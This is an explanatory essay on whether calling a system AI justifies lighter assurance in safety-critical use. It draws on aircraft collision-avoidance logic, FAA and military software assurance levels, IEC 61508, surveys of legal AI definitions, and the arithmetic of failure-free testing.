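# Whether calling a system AI justifies lower control or understanding requirements in safety-critical use

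## What is being asked, and how much does the label AI tell a regulator?

A safety-critical system, such as an airliner, pacemaker, car brake or guided weapon, is one that can kill or seriously injure people if it fails or misbehaves. Public authorities allow such systems into service only after the maker has supplied assurance, meaning the evidence and activities that justify confidence that a system's risks are acceptable. Some of that evidence concerns whether people can control the system, and some concerns whether they understand how it works. Artificial intelligence makes both kinds of evidence harder to produce, because a trained component learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules an engineer wrote. The question is whether a product may be held to lighter requirements than a conventional product doing the same job because its maker or a law calls it AI.

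Engineers have built one safety function both ways in aviation. Regulators around the world require large transport aircraft to carry TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously near. Engineers wrote and adjusted its rules by hand over many years. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) describes the calculation. The logic divides the distance to the other aircraft by the closing speed to get the time to closest approach. If that time is below a threshold, and the altitude gap may be too small over the same interval, the pilot gets an advisory.

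A newer design uses neural networks, programs that acquire their behaviour by adjusting numerical weights against example data. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) trained such networks at the German Aerospace Center on a simplified, open-source version of the task. Nine networks handle vertical manoeuvres, one for each advisory the pilot may already be following. Each takes in the altitude difference between the two aircraft, the vertical speed of both and the time to closest approach, and returns a score for every possible advisory. The system selects the advisory with the highest score, without a hand-written rule for when to climb.

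The networks learned to imitate a table of precomputed answers, and engineers want them because the table is too big for the aircraft. Even a thinned-out table for drones takes more than 2 gigabytes, while the latest flight management computers from GE Aerospace have 512 megabytes of memory. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) reports that an alternative made of 45 networks takes about 3 megabytes, but that there is no proof it would prevent a collision from every starting position. The network version is still at the research stage. A regulator that received both the table and the networks would have to decide what to require of each, when a wrong advisory from either could steer one aircraft towards the other.

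People may not understand even the hand-written product, TCAS II, very well. They can read every line, but few can say why all the lines are there. Kochenderfer and colleagues found that TCAS II contained rules of thumb "whose justification has been lost", and that an attempt to correct one part of the logic had unexpectedly affected other parts. In an article from the Flight Safety Foundation, a collision-avoidance specialist says that only "a small set of people really understand the pseudocode", the structured text that specifies the rules.

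### Control, understanding and certification

A control requirement means that designers or operators must be able to keep a system's behaviour within set bounds, and to override or stop it. Both collision-avoidance products can meet such a requirement. The networks only advise, and their design rules out some sequences, such as advising a climb immediately after advising a hard descent. Maggard (2023), in *Collision Avoidance Systems*, a presentation for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), quotes the agency's guidance that TCAS II leaves the pilot's basic authority and responsibility intact.

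An understanding requirement can mean that designers must be able to explain why the system behaves as it does, or that users must be able to check the basis of its outputs. These are often confused, but a system can meet one requirement without meeting the other. Designers may understand a mechanism thoroughly while users can't check its outputs. A pilot who hears the automated instruction "climb" has seconds to act, and may see from the window or instruments that climbing would be unsafe, but has no time to redo the calculation. Conversely, anyone can check a proposed seating plan for a dinner without knowing how the software produced it.

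Automatic defibrillators show the difference most clearly, because the user is often a passer-by who cannot read a heart trace. *Fully Convolutional Deep Neural Networks with Optimized Hyperparameters*, a study of trained heart-rhythm detectors, uses the American Heart Association's 1997 performance goals as its benchmark. On clean recordings, the device should recognise more than 90% of cases of ventricular fibrillation, a rhythm that needs a shock, and should withhold the shock for more than 99% of normal rhythms. The goals don't specify how the device should reach its decision or what the passer-by should understand, so the assurance has to come from something other than the user's understanding.

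Certification is an authority's formal acceptance of the evidence. In US aviation, it ends in an airworthiness approval, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* (2026) defines as a document certifying that an aircraft or part conforms to its approved design and is in a condition for safe operation.

### The level of assurance and the means of showing it

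An authority makes two decisions when it sets requirements for a product. The first is the level of assurance, meaning how safe the product has to be and how sure the authority has to be of that. The second is the means of compliance, the method a developer uses to show that the product meets a requirement. An authority can change the means without changing the level, and aviation authorities have already done so with a product that falls between TCAS II and the neural network.

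That product is ACAS Xa, the intended successor to TCAS II. Instead of writing rules for when to climb, its engineers built statistical models of how aircraft move, assigned penalties to collisions and needless alerts, and had a computer work out the action with the lowest expected penalty in every situation. The output is a large table of numbers. When Kochenderfer and colleagues proposed the approach in 2010, they expected the core of certification, rigorous simulation and flight tests, to stay the same. But an engineer might be unable to read the resulting logic, so they expected that the safety community would have to gain confidence in the methods that generated it.

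Regulators set safety requirements for ACAS Xa as demanding as those for TCAS II. Maggard's presentation sets out the same criteria for both. A missing or incorrect advisory counts as a hazardous failure, and any software whose undetected failure could cause one must meet Level B of DO-178C, the aviation software standard. Level B is the standard's second most demanding level. The European Union (2025) later let operators of larger turbine-powered aeroplanes meet the same equipment requirement with either the older logic or ACAS Xa. This precedent is limited because ACAS Xa is a fixed table in which an engineer can look up any entry, and a neural network is harder to inspect.

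The same presentation also shows that a regulator can relax "how safe" without relaxing "how sure". The FAA tolerates a higher probability of failure in these systems than is usual for Level B, but it did not relax the rigour required of the software work. It tolerates the higher probability because pilots can see other aircraft and air traffic controllers keep them separated, and both protections are independent of the system. The FAA makes this allowance for both TCAS II and ACAS Xa.

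US law has long allowed the FAA to judge a novel design by different standards while requiring the same level of safety. Under a rule that dates from 1967, when a design feature is so novel that existing standards do not fit it, the FAA writes special conditions for it. These must contain whatever standards the agency finds necessary to establish a level of safety "equivalent to that established in the regulations" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). A neighbouring provision lets an applicant miss a particular airworthiness requirement if other factors compensate by providing an equivalent level of safety.

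### Four possible answers

The authority reviewing the neural network could ask for a lower level, such as a less demanding software grade or a higher tolerated rate of wrong advisories, on the ground that nobody can do better with a network.

A regulator could instead require the same level of assurance by the same means. For ordinary software, developers break written requirements down until each one corresponds to a piece of code that a reviewer can read. A neural network has weights instead of such code, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. Christensen and colleagues report that developers have fitted machine learning into the conventional process for some less critical uses, up to Level C, including a program that classifies runway signs. The standard methods do not extend to more critical levels. Collision avoidance is Level B, one level above, so a regulator that insisted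 on the same means would exclude the network however well it performed.

A third answer is to require the same level but allow other means of reaching it, as the German study illustrates. The researchers ran their networks on every grid point in the original table, about 36 million for the vertical task, and stored the correct answer wherever a network got it wrong. The device checks this store first and uses the network only when it finds no entry. In the best configurations, the networks reproduced at least 97% of the data and the store supplied the rest, so the combination agrees with the table at every grid point, whether or not anyone can explain the networks' weights.

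The result is strong, but it supports only a narrow claim. Real aircraft fly between the grid points, and the full specifications cover state spaces up to ten thousand times larger than those of the simplified systems. Agreement with the table proves only that the network copies the table faithfully. Simulation and flight tests must still establish whether the table itself keeps aircraft apart, as they had to before anyone trained a network.

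The authority could instead ask for a higher level than it asks of TCAS II, perhaps a lower rate of wrong advisories or a stricter software grade, because learned behaviour may fail in ways nobody has thought to look for.

The third answer is attractive but also the easiest to abuse. If the new evidence supports less confidence than the old evidence did, the authority has lowered the required level while believing it has changed only the means of meeting it. Calling the new evidence "equivalent" doesn't prevent this. Someone still has to judge, for example, whether agreement on a grid deserves as much trust as a reviewed set of rules. That judgement can err in either direction, since the reviewed rules may have lost their justification years ago.

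In a paper for the September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific civil aviation directors in Kuala Lumpur, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) wrote: "Introduction of AI technology cannot lower safety expectations." EASA therefore rejects the first answer. The paper's next sentence focuses on the additional evidence, controls and oversight needed where AI can affect safety, which could support either the third answer or the fourth. The paper's reasons favour the third. Performance depends heavily on training data, developers may be unable to describe behaviour fully through requirements, and a system may be sensitive to changes in its surroundings. Extra evidence on those points fills gaps left by the usual evidence without changing the standard the system must meet.

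EASA accepts less assurance for some AI. Under the paper, effort should be in proportion to the safety risk and to how far people rely on the system. A software tool needs qualification if people rely on its outputs unchecked in safety-related work, but it may not need its own qualification if someone fully and independently verifies those outputs. Because the checking is what justifies the lower requirement, a conventional tool in the same position would have an equally good claim to it.

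A discussion paper is not binding, and EASA says it does not expect other countries to copy its model. The FAA nonetheless takes much the same position. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety includes "Use existing aviation safety requirements" among its principles. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, the agency wants a new approach because designers can normally explain every aspect of a design readily, and with AI this is not the case. That is a reason for new ways of meeting safety requirements, but it has no bearing on how many collisions are acceptable.

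### How little the label says

A product has the AI label if its maker, a law or a regulator describes it as AI. The label is separate from what the product does and how its makers built it. Any of the four answers could depend on the label only if it identified the products that need different treatment. It does this badly even for ACAS Xa. The table on board is the same whatever the method is called, but Maggard calls the method "Optimized Resolution Logic" in a presentation, while the International Federation of Airworthiness, writing about the same mathematics, calls it "in plain terms, machine learning".

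Legal definitions do not settle what counts as AI. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Weitzel, *Wayne Law Review*, 2025) examines one hundred laws, national strategies and international agreements on AI from sixty-two jurisdictions and international bodies. Weitzel searched news reports, tracking services, law firms' client alerts and think tanks, and kept documents that dealt specifically with AI and that a government or international body had adopted. He coded the definitions by hand, word by word, and grouped the words by theme. A quarter of the jurisdictions use definitions broad enough to include a sundial, and another third offer no definition. Of the hundred documents, 32 have no definition, including the Bletchley Declaration from the first international AI safety summit.

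The sundial qualifies as AI because many definitions require only something engineered or machine-based and add little that would exclude a simple device. A twenty-dollar wristwatch qualifies too. The most common element, autonomy or decision-making, appears in 54 of the hundred documents. Learning or adapting appears in 46, which leaves 22 definitions that do not mention it, and only 17 name a particular kind of architecture, such as statistical modelling. TCAS II is a machine that reaches a recommendation without a human requesting one. Read literally, a fair number of these definitions would cover it as readily as the neural network, so a rule that lowered the requirements for AI would lower them for both systems.

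Weitzel says that the survey's list is not comprehensive, one person did the coding, and many of the documents are strategies in which the definition has no legal effect. A court is unlikely to call a sundial AI, whatever the wording, so the percentages are a poor guide to how judges would decide cases. They are more useful for judging whether drafters agree on what AI means, and they strongly suggest that drafters do not.

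Weitzel raises another problem, which matters more for safety than the sundial example. Forty-eight of the documents define AI as a "system", but none of those reviewed specifies where a system ends. In the German design, a store of correct answers overrules a network where the network is known to fail. The label "AI" could apply to the network, the combined device, or the aircraft that carries it. If a rule eased requirements for "AI systems", that choice would determine how much of the aircraft escaped ordinary scrutiny.

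New Zealand's charter on government algorithms commits its signatories to focus on algorithms with a high risk of unintended consequences or a significant impact if things go wrong, instead of defining "algorithm" technically. Similarly, the FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) is about automation and treats AI as one of several developments behind it.

David Parnas, a computer scientist known for insisting on engineering discipline in software, had already complained in his 2017 *Communications of the ACM* column, *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, that he had first heard the term more than fifty years before and had yet to hear a scientific definition. *My Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (Parnas, 2018) lists five things that people mean by it, from plain automation to "a lazy way to solve a problem". He argues that the term hides how a system works,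 which may be by a well-structured algorithm that someone can show to be correct or by a set of heuristics with unknown limits.

Parnas defines a heuristic as a rule of thumb that rests on experience without support from theory, and that sometimes gives the wrong answer. People can use such rules safely because they usually notice when following one would be stupid, whereas a computer follows the rule regardless. He illustrates the alternative, building a mathematical model, with an example about heating controls. One program watched each room and switched the heating or cooling on as needed. A rival team modelled how heat moves through the whole building, including where the sun falls on it, and their system held temperatures steadier on less energy. In a reply to a reader in *Toward an Equation that Anticipates AI Risks*, published in Communications of the ACM, Parnas summarized his worry: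 programs that come from AI methods instead of solid mathematical models.

Parnas's test sorts collision avoidance products differently than the AI label would predict. TCAS II, which nobody markets as AI, is full of heuristics. ACAS Xa, which some call machine learning, starts from an explicit model of aircraft behaviour and a stated penalty for each outcome. The neural network on its own is a heuristic in Parnas's sense, because it is a usually correct imitation of the table. With the store of corrections added, it comes close to meeting his condition that a program may use heuristics if the correctness of its results does not depend on them. It meets that condition at the grid points.

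The same kind of network can also fail the test. The German researchers could check theirs exhaustively because it has only a few numerical inputs and a table of correct answers already existed. A network that detects runways in camera images has no such table to copy, and nobody can list every possible image. Both networks would be labelled AI, but the evidence available for them is almost entirely different.

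In his 2017 column, Parnas thought neural networks fit only for simple tasks and expected conventional algorithms to beat them. That was doubtful even then. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a tool for proving properties of neural networks, reports that a network can sometimes outperform the collision-avoidance table it was meant to approximate, but adds that such a network "presents new certification challenges". A network can perform well and still have weak evidence behind it, and Parnas mostly cared about the evidence.

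He also claimed more than his argument supports when he wrote, "We cannot trust a device unless we know how it works." Airlines have trusted TCAS II for decades, although only a few specialists can follow its logic. Kochenderfer and colleagues cite studies showing that it significantly reduces collision risk when other safeguards have failed. That trust came largely from simulated encounters and experience in service, and only partly from understanding its rules.

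## Which properties decide how much assurance a system needs?

The FAA put both TCAS II and ACAS Xa at Level B because of the harm a missing or wrong advisory could cause. Engineers in aviation, industry and defence set assurance levels in much the same way. They name the function, list the ways it can fail, grade how bad each failure would be, and work out who or what could step in before anyone gets hurt. Then they look up the level in a table.

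Suppose a manufacturer trains a neural network to find the runway in pictures from a camera in an airliner's nose, and the same camera, network and weights are used in three roles. As a display aid, the network supplies an outline of the runway, which a screen shows to a pilot who lands by hand. In a supervised landing, the autopilot steers by the network's output while the pilot watches and can take over. In a pilotless landing, the aircraft steers by the same output and nobody, on board or on the ground, can take over. The gradings here are illustrative, since a manufacturer would have to settle the real ones with the authority.

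### From the function to the level

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments*, a final rule published in August 2024, standardised the criteria for assessing the systems of large passenger aircraft. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains one way to meet those criteria, though a manufacturer may propose another.

The work begins with a functional hazard assessment, which examines what would happen if each function of the aircraft stopped or went wrong. The FAA notes that, at the level of the whole aircraft, these failure conditions do not depend on how engineers have implemented the function. The runway function can supply no position, supply a wrong one, or report a runway where there is none. Hand-written image-processing code could fail in the same ways and with the same effects. The agency makes a similar point about systems that warn of windshear, a sudden change in the wind.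 The software may be complex, but its possible failures are false alerts, misleading information and loss of the warning.

The technology matters at the next stage, when engineers search the chosen design for further failures. If the network shared a computer with the altitude display, a crash of that computer could disable both. Engineers still grade each new failure by its effect, regardless of whether the law requires the function. Failure of the compulsory position lights may be only minor, while an optional autopilot may be capable of catastrophic failures.

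The FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes by severity and requires the more severe ones to be less likely. Each class corresponds to one of five design assurance levels for software and complex electronics, according to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*.

| Severity class | Typical effect | How often the FAA tolerates it | Target rate per flight hour | Design assurance level |
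|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | None | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | Once or more in the life of each aircraft | About 1 in 1,000 or less | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, physical distress, possibly injuries | Several times in the life of a number of aircraft | About 1 in 100,000 or less | C |
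| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, an overloaded crew, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | A few times in the life of all aircraft of the type | About 1 in 10 million or less | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Never expected in the life of all aircraft of the type | About 1 in a billion or less | A |

Engineers calculate each average rate by dividing the number of times they expect the failure, over the life of every aircraft of the type, by the total hours those aircraft will fly. A thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would need more than 300 years to reach a billion hours. The figures date from the Concorde programme. The FAA treats them as a guide and does not accept a calculated rate of one failure in a billion hours if experience indicates that the failure can happen. Manufacturers need not calculate a rate for minor conditions.

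The manufacturer must also ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophic condition, and has to assume that any single part will fail at some point, however reliable it is.

Failure rates are a suitable measure for parts that wear out or break at random, such as a camera's power supply, but not for mistakes in requirements or design, which are present from the first flight. Engineers used to catch such mistakes by testing a system exhaustively, but a complex system has too many possible states for that. The FAA therefore accepts development assurance, a planned programme of reviews, analyses and tests for finding and correcting mistakes, and it expects more rigour when the possible effects are more severe. A network that puts the runway in the wrong place whenever the sun is low has a mistake of this kind and will repeat it in the same light on every aircraft, so its assurance level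 matters more than any rate of random breakdown.

The required depth of the safety analysis also depends on severity, and on how novel the system is. If a system closely resembles one already in service, the FAA may accept engineering judgement and a good service record, sometimes even for catastrophic conditions. It regards a system as conventional only if its purpose, technology and use all closely match those of approved systems in common use. A neural network that guides landings has no such predecessors, so its maker would have to do the full analysis. The same would be true of any unfamiliar mechanism, and its novelty would not change the severity class.

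### Who could step in, and how soon

The severity of a failure depends partly on the system's control authority, meaning how far its output can take effect without a person or another system being able to stop it in time. When a manufacturer grades a failure, the FAA lets it count the crew's ability to notice the problem and limit the damage, but only if the aircraft gives a warning, the crew recognises it, and they have a reasonable prospect of acting correctly in time without exceptional skill or strength. The manufacturer must also examine what would happen if the pilots responded late or did nothing, and it may not use their vigilance as a substitute for sound design.

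This part of the method relies much more on judgment than the failure rates do. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put a probability on pilot error, so specialists judge whether the crew would cope, using a simulator if necessary. If they conclude that it would, the analysis assumes the crew will always act correctly, with no intermediate value for a pilot who usually copes. In its September 2025 framework for aircraft automation, the FAA acknowledges that traditional methods of assessing failures leave out the range of pilot behaviour and performance.

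Warnings need assurance of their own. If a failure would be catastrophic only when nobody notices it, the manufacturer must show that the combination of the failure and the loss of its warning is extremely improbable. The loss of a warning also counts as a major failure condition by itself unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. A manufacturer that justifies a lower assurance level for the runway network by relying on the pilot must therefore also show that the alert is dependable.

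### One camera function at three levels

On a clear day, a pilot who lands by hand can see the runway through the windscreen. If the outline on the screen disappears or sits in the wrong place, the pilot is slightly distracted but can disregard it. That is a minor failure condition, so the software needs Level D. Suppose faults in the camera and its computer produce a wrong outline once in 100,000 flight hours. The target for a minor condition is once in 1,000 flight hours, so the hardware produces a wrong outline a hundred times less often than the target allows.

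The same display needs a higher assurance level in low cloud. A pilot who cannot see the runway cannot check the displayed outline against it, and may follow the outline towards the ground beside the runway. The failure condition could then be hazardous or worse, and Level D would not be enough. The FAA counts bad weather among the factors that can make a failure more severe. If the aircraft's design allows for flight in cloud, the analysis should usually treat an encounter with cloud as certain, so the manufacturer cannot justify a lower level by arguing that cloud is rare.

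In a supervised landing, a wrong position makes the autopilot steer towards the wrong spot, and the pilot has to notice, disconnect it and fly the approach. If the pilot has enough time, this significantly increases workload and significantly reduces the safety margin, so the failure condition is major and the software needs Level C. The hardware that fails once in 100,000 hours now only just meets its target. Close to the ground, though, a late response could mean a crash. The manufacturer might have to make the system return control to the pilot at a set height, or accept a higher level because of the last few seconds.

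If no pilot can take over, an aircraft that steers toward the wrong spot is likely to crash with everyone aboard. That makes the failure condition catastrophic, so the software needs Level A assurance. The hardware fails at the same rate as it did when the system was a display aid, but that rate is now 10,000 times the allowed limit.

The design needs a second, independent safeguard, because even with better hardware, one wrong position from one source could destroy the aircraft. The FAA calculates the limit for designs in which a part may fail after its backup has already failed unnoticed. If the part fails once in 100,000 flight hours, the chance that the backup has already failed may be no more than one in 10,000, so that the combined failure occurs no more than once in a billion flight hours. The manufacturer may use such a design only after showing that further protection, such as a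 monitor that would reveal the failed backup, is impractical.

The level has risen from D to C to A, although the network is the same. It can also fall, since the FAA suggests that Level D may be appropriate for small drones even for systems whose failure could lead to loss of control. A small drone that used the network to land itself might therefore need no more rigour than the display aid in an airliner, although no pilot could intervene.

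The FAA also proposes that developers introduce AI first in functions whose failure would have minor effects, and move to more critical functions as they gain experience. This gives developers an easier start, but each function's assurance level still depends on how serious its failure would be. The agency expects the usual method of assigning levels to work for trained components that no longer change, even though the usual software evidence does not work for them.

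### Why the FAA classifies tasks

The three roles correspond to three of the four categories in the FAA's 2025 framework. Assistive automation, such as the display aid, helps the pilot with a task but cannot perform it alone. Supervised automation performs the task while the pilot monitors it, and must leave the pilot able to take over. Autonomous automation performs the task unsupervised, and the pilot has no means of performing it. The remaining category, alternative automation, covers systems that can work without supervision but perhaps not in all conditions. An example would be a system that lands the aircraft unsupervised in clear weather but leaves landings in fog to the pilot.

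Whether automation is supervised or autonomous significantly affects how reliable it must be and how the pilot must qualify to use it. With supervised automation, the pilot can deal with situations the designers did not foresee. Autonomous automation must identify and carry out the right behaviour in every possible operating condition, because nobody can intervene in that task.

The FAA applies these categories to tasks. It considers terms such as "autonomous aircraft" too broad and "not conducive to defining an appropriate set of requirements" or a method of approval. An airliner might manage its fuel without the pilot, hold its course under supervision and depend on the pilot to land. Someone who knew only that the aircraft was autonomous, or that it used AI, could not tell which of those tasks might kill people if they went wrong or whether a pilot could prevent it. The FAA expects that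 designers may have to divide even a single task, such as navigation, into smaller ones. It also separates control tasks, such as those of an autopilot, from information tasks, such as calculating fuel for a display, because the criteria for approving them differ.

A category such as "autonomous" cannot set the assurance level by itself, because it describes who performs the task, not what happens if the task goes wrong. For example, software that dims the passengers' reading lights and cannot be overridden by the crew is autonomous but harmless.

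Classifying tasks one at a time can also miss risks that the tasks create together. The FAA warns that the combined complexity of all the automated tasks can become a significant risk, since the pilot has to predict how the systems will behave in time to intervene. Its system safety guidance similarly warns that several failures that are minor or major individually may be hazardous or catastrophic together. A manufacturer therefore has to assess the whole aircraft before it can rely on the separate classifications.

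### Severity crossed with control

The US military rates severity and control on separate scales, using a method from the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, which covers weapons and other defence systems. The standard is still in force, as amended in September 2023 by Change 1, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). In a presentation titled *MIL-STD-882E*, Defense Department officials DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported that reviewers had identified 62 gaps and that the Air Force would prepare a new edition, 882F, if the department approved a revision. The Air Force (2026) still cited 882E in a supplement to its safety instructions dated 1 May 2026.

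Engineers estimate hardware's probability of failure from historical data, but most programs serve one application and have no comparable record. The Department of Defense therefore adopted a separate method for software, which combines the severity of a possible accident with the software's degree of control over the hardware.

On the military scale, an accident is catastrophic if it could cause a death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. A critical accident could cause permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. A marginal accident could injure someone badly enough to miss a day of work, and a negligible one would do less harm. This scale is not interchangeable with the FAA's, which reserves "catastrophic" for two or more deaths.

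The 2012 text gives each combination an index from 1, the strictest, to 5.

| Degree of software control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: the software controls hazardous hardware and nobody can safely intervene in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: independent safeguards have time to intervene, or an operator must act at once on what the software displays | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
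| Redundant fault tolerant: a person or another system must complete the command, or use the information, and several independent safeguards exist | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential: the software informs decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. At index 2 they may leave out the code analysis, and at index 3 the design analysis as well. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no safety work beyond the assessment that assigned the software to that level.

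On this scale, the runway display in clear weather is influential and gets index 3, because a bad landing could kill. The supervised landing is semi-autonomous and gets index 1, the same as the pilotless landing. The required assurance therefore increases only when the software's output begins to steer the aircraft. When an accident could kill, having a pilot with time to intervene does not reduce the requirement, and only redundant safeguards relax it to index 2. In civil aviation, by contrast, a credible intervention by the pilot can lower the severity class. The military approach leaves less room for optimistic claims about operators, but developers may have to analyse code line by line for a system whose errors an operator could easily correct.

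The software behind a display is semi-autonomous if an operator has to act on the display immediately to prevent an accident, so displays do not automatically get the lighter treatment. TCAS II and its neural-network counterpart would probably both belong in the semi-autonomous row, although neither moves the aircraft's controls. Air traffic control and the pilots' lookout are independent safeguards that could move both systems down a row.

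A military programme can leave out some of the required work, but if developers do not complete the tasks for index 1, they must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager then either pays for the missing work or prepares a formal assessment so that someone with the necessary authority can accept the high risk. A representative of the system's users must agree before the risk is accepted. These terms apply to all software, including neural networks.

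### A scheme that mentions AI

Many process plants, railways and other industrial operations rely on IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, or on standards derived from it. Engineers identify a hazard and work out how much a safety function, such as an emergency shutdown, must reduce the risk. The required reduction determines which of four safety integrity levels the function must meet, with level 4 the most demanding. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (Sovrano and Masetti, 2022) gives as examples nuclear power plants for level 4, railway station management for level 3, and the chemical industry for levels 1 and 2.

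Unlike the FAA's severity classes and the military matrix, IEC 61508 names AI. According to Sovrano and Masetti, it lists AI as "not recommended" at level 2 or above. They attribute this to properties of the software, since AI may make it harder to show that a program meets its specification, keep the design free of inherent faults, understand and predict the program's behaviour, and test it.

The recommendation is against one way of building the function, and it applies after engineers have set the level. A shutdown system that needs level 3 still needs level 3 if its maker uses a neural network. However, the label "AI" is a poor guide to whether the reasons for the recommendation apply. Sovrano and Masetti observe that rule-based AI can be explainable by design, while some modern machine-learning systems are completely unexplainable. The maker of a short, readable set of rules might therefore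 have to defend it against a warning that fits only a neural network.

Sovrano and Masetti also found that ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, did not discourage AI only because it did not mention it. That omission gives little reason to think that a neural network needs less scrutiny in a car than in a chemical plant.

### Properties that add risks of their own

Some properties of a system make failures more likely or harder to foresee without making any one failure worse. The FAA distinguishes learned AI, which developers train and then freeze before use, from learning AI, which continues to change in service. The runway network is learned AI, and each new version has to go through assurance before it flies. If the network adjusted its weights after every landing, the authority could not approve each version, so the assurance would have to cover the learning process. The network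 might also get worse with experience. The FAA treats the assurance of learning AI as a research problem and thinks it may need new rules, such as continuous monitoring or repeated certification.

Learning in service does not change the consequences of an aircraft steering for the wrong spot, so the pilotless landing stays at Level A. But it may make the evidence needed for that level so hard to produce that the manufacturer has to freeze the network. The level would need to be reassessed only if the system could learn to do something new, because that could add failure conditions to the original list.

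Identical copies matter more, because they can change the assurance level. Suppose the manufacturer fits two cameras and runs the same network on each. If each one fails from a random hardware fault once in 100,000 hours, and the faults are independent, both will fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. But if the network mistakes a patch of wet tarmac for a runway, both copies may make the same mistake at the same moment, and the second copy then gives no protection. The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, and it lists errors in requirements and design among the possible common causes.

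In a pilotless landing, the function is already at Level A, so the shared mistake changes only the design and the evidence. The manufacturer has to find a backup that works differently. In other cases the level has to rise. The FAA lets a manufacturer grade a failure as less severe if another system, unaffected by the failure, keeps doing the same job. If that other system is a copy with the same weakness, the lower grade is no longer justified.

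Identical copies also fly on different aircraft, and the civil scheme handles that less well. Its target rates are averages over the whole fleet, so ten accidents in one afternoon after a faulty software update count the same as ten accidents spread over twenty years. Its severity classes describe harm to one aircraft and the people in or near it, and there is no class above catastrophic for a failure that affects many aircraft at once. A regulator could reasonably want more assurance against such a failure, but the same argument would apply to hand-written software, which airlines also install in identical copies.

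A system's sensitivity to changed conditions usually affects only the evidence its developer needs. The developer has to define the operating domain, which is the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work, and show that the system works throughout it. Fresh snow or repainted markings might change the network's output even if they make no difference to a pilot, so the developer of the runway function has more conditions to cover than the developer of a radio altimeter. The FAA expects developers of learned AI to consider the conditions a product will meet over its whole life. If those conditions later change, the agency would use the same in-service safety programme as for conventional designs.

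A system may need a higher assurance level when the same condition can disable both it and the person meant to correct it. A low sun ahead of the aircraft could dazzle both the camera and the pilot. The supervised landing got Level C on the assumption that the pilot would see the autopilot heading for the wrong place, but a dazzled pilot might not. The manufacturer would have to exclude such approaches from the operating domain or add a safeguard that does not depend on light, such as a radio beam from the runway. Otherwise the supervised landing would need a higher level, perhaps the same one as the landing with no pilot.

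## Can good test results replace an understanding of how a system works?

Once an authority has set the assurance level, the manufacturer has to show that the system meets it. The most direct way is to run the system for a long time and count its failures. Engineers call this black-box testing because testers look only at inputs and outputs and don't need to know how the system works inside. It suits neural networks because nobody can match their weights to written requirements. If a long enough run without failure were sufficient evidence, a manufacturer wouldn't have to explain how the product works, whether it contained a network or hand-written code.

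### How long a test has to last

If a system fails at random, at a steady average rate of r failures per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718. A system that fails once in 1,000 hours on average therefore has a 37% chance of completing a 1,000-hour test without a failure, and a 5% chance of completing a 3,000-hour test without one.

Testers want a test so long that a system with an unacceptable rate would probably fail it. If they want confidence C that the rate is below r, a system at exactly that rate must have a chance of no more than 1 − C of passing. Setting e^(−rT) equal to 1 − C and solving for T gives the minimum length of a failure-free test:

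T ≥ −ln(1 − C) / r

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the test has to last about three times the average interval between failures at the rate the testers want to rule out. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes this confidence as the extent to which a test challenges an unreliable system, which is different from the probability that this particular system is safe.

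The table applies the formula to the FAA's target rates for each severity class. The FAA does not ask for this calculation for software, but the figures indicate what testing would have to achieve if it were the only evidence.

| Severity class | Target rate per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | One unit running day and night | 100 units running day and night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
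| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,420 years | 34 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 3,420 years |

A manufacturer with a hundred test units could demonstrate the rate for major failures in four months. Demonstrating the rate for catastrophic failures would take a thousand airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, about 1,000 years. Accepting less confidence helps little, since even 50% confidence requires 693 million hours of testing. A single failure during the test raises its required length from about 3 to about 4.7 times the target interval between failures, even if the engineers don't fix the fault.

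### Attempts to shorten the test

In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, examined ways that engineers had proposed to get around this limit. One was to fit a curve to the falling failure rate as programmers remove bugs, and use it to predict the failure rate of the finished program. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. One program gave wrong answers to 98% of inputs after programmers removed its first bug and to 0.08% after they removed the sixth. According to the fitted curve, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. The 23rd would show up so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. Across the six programs, the estimated time to find the last bug ranged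 from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

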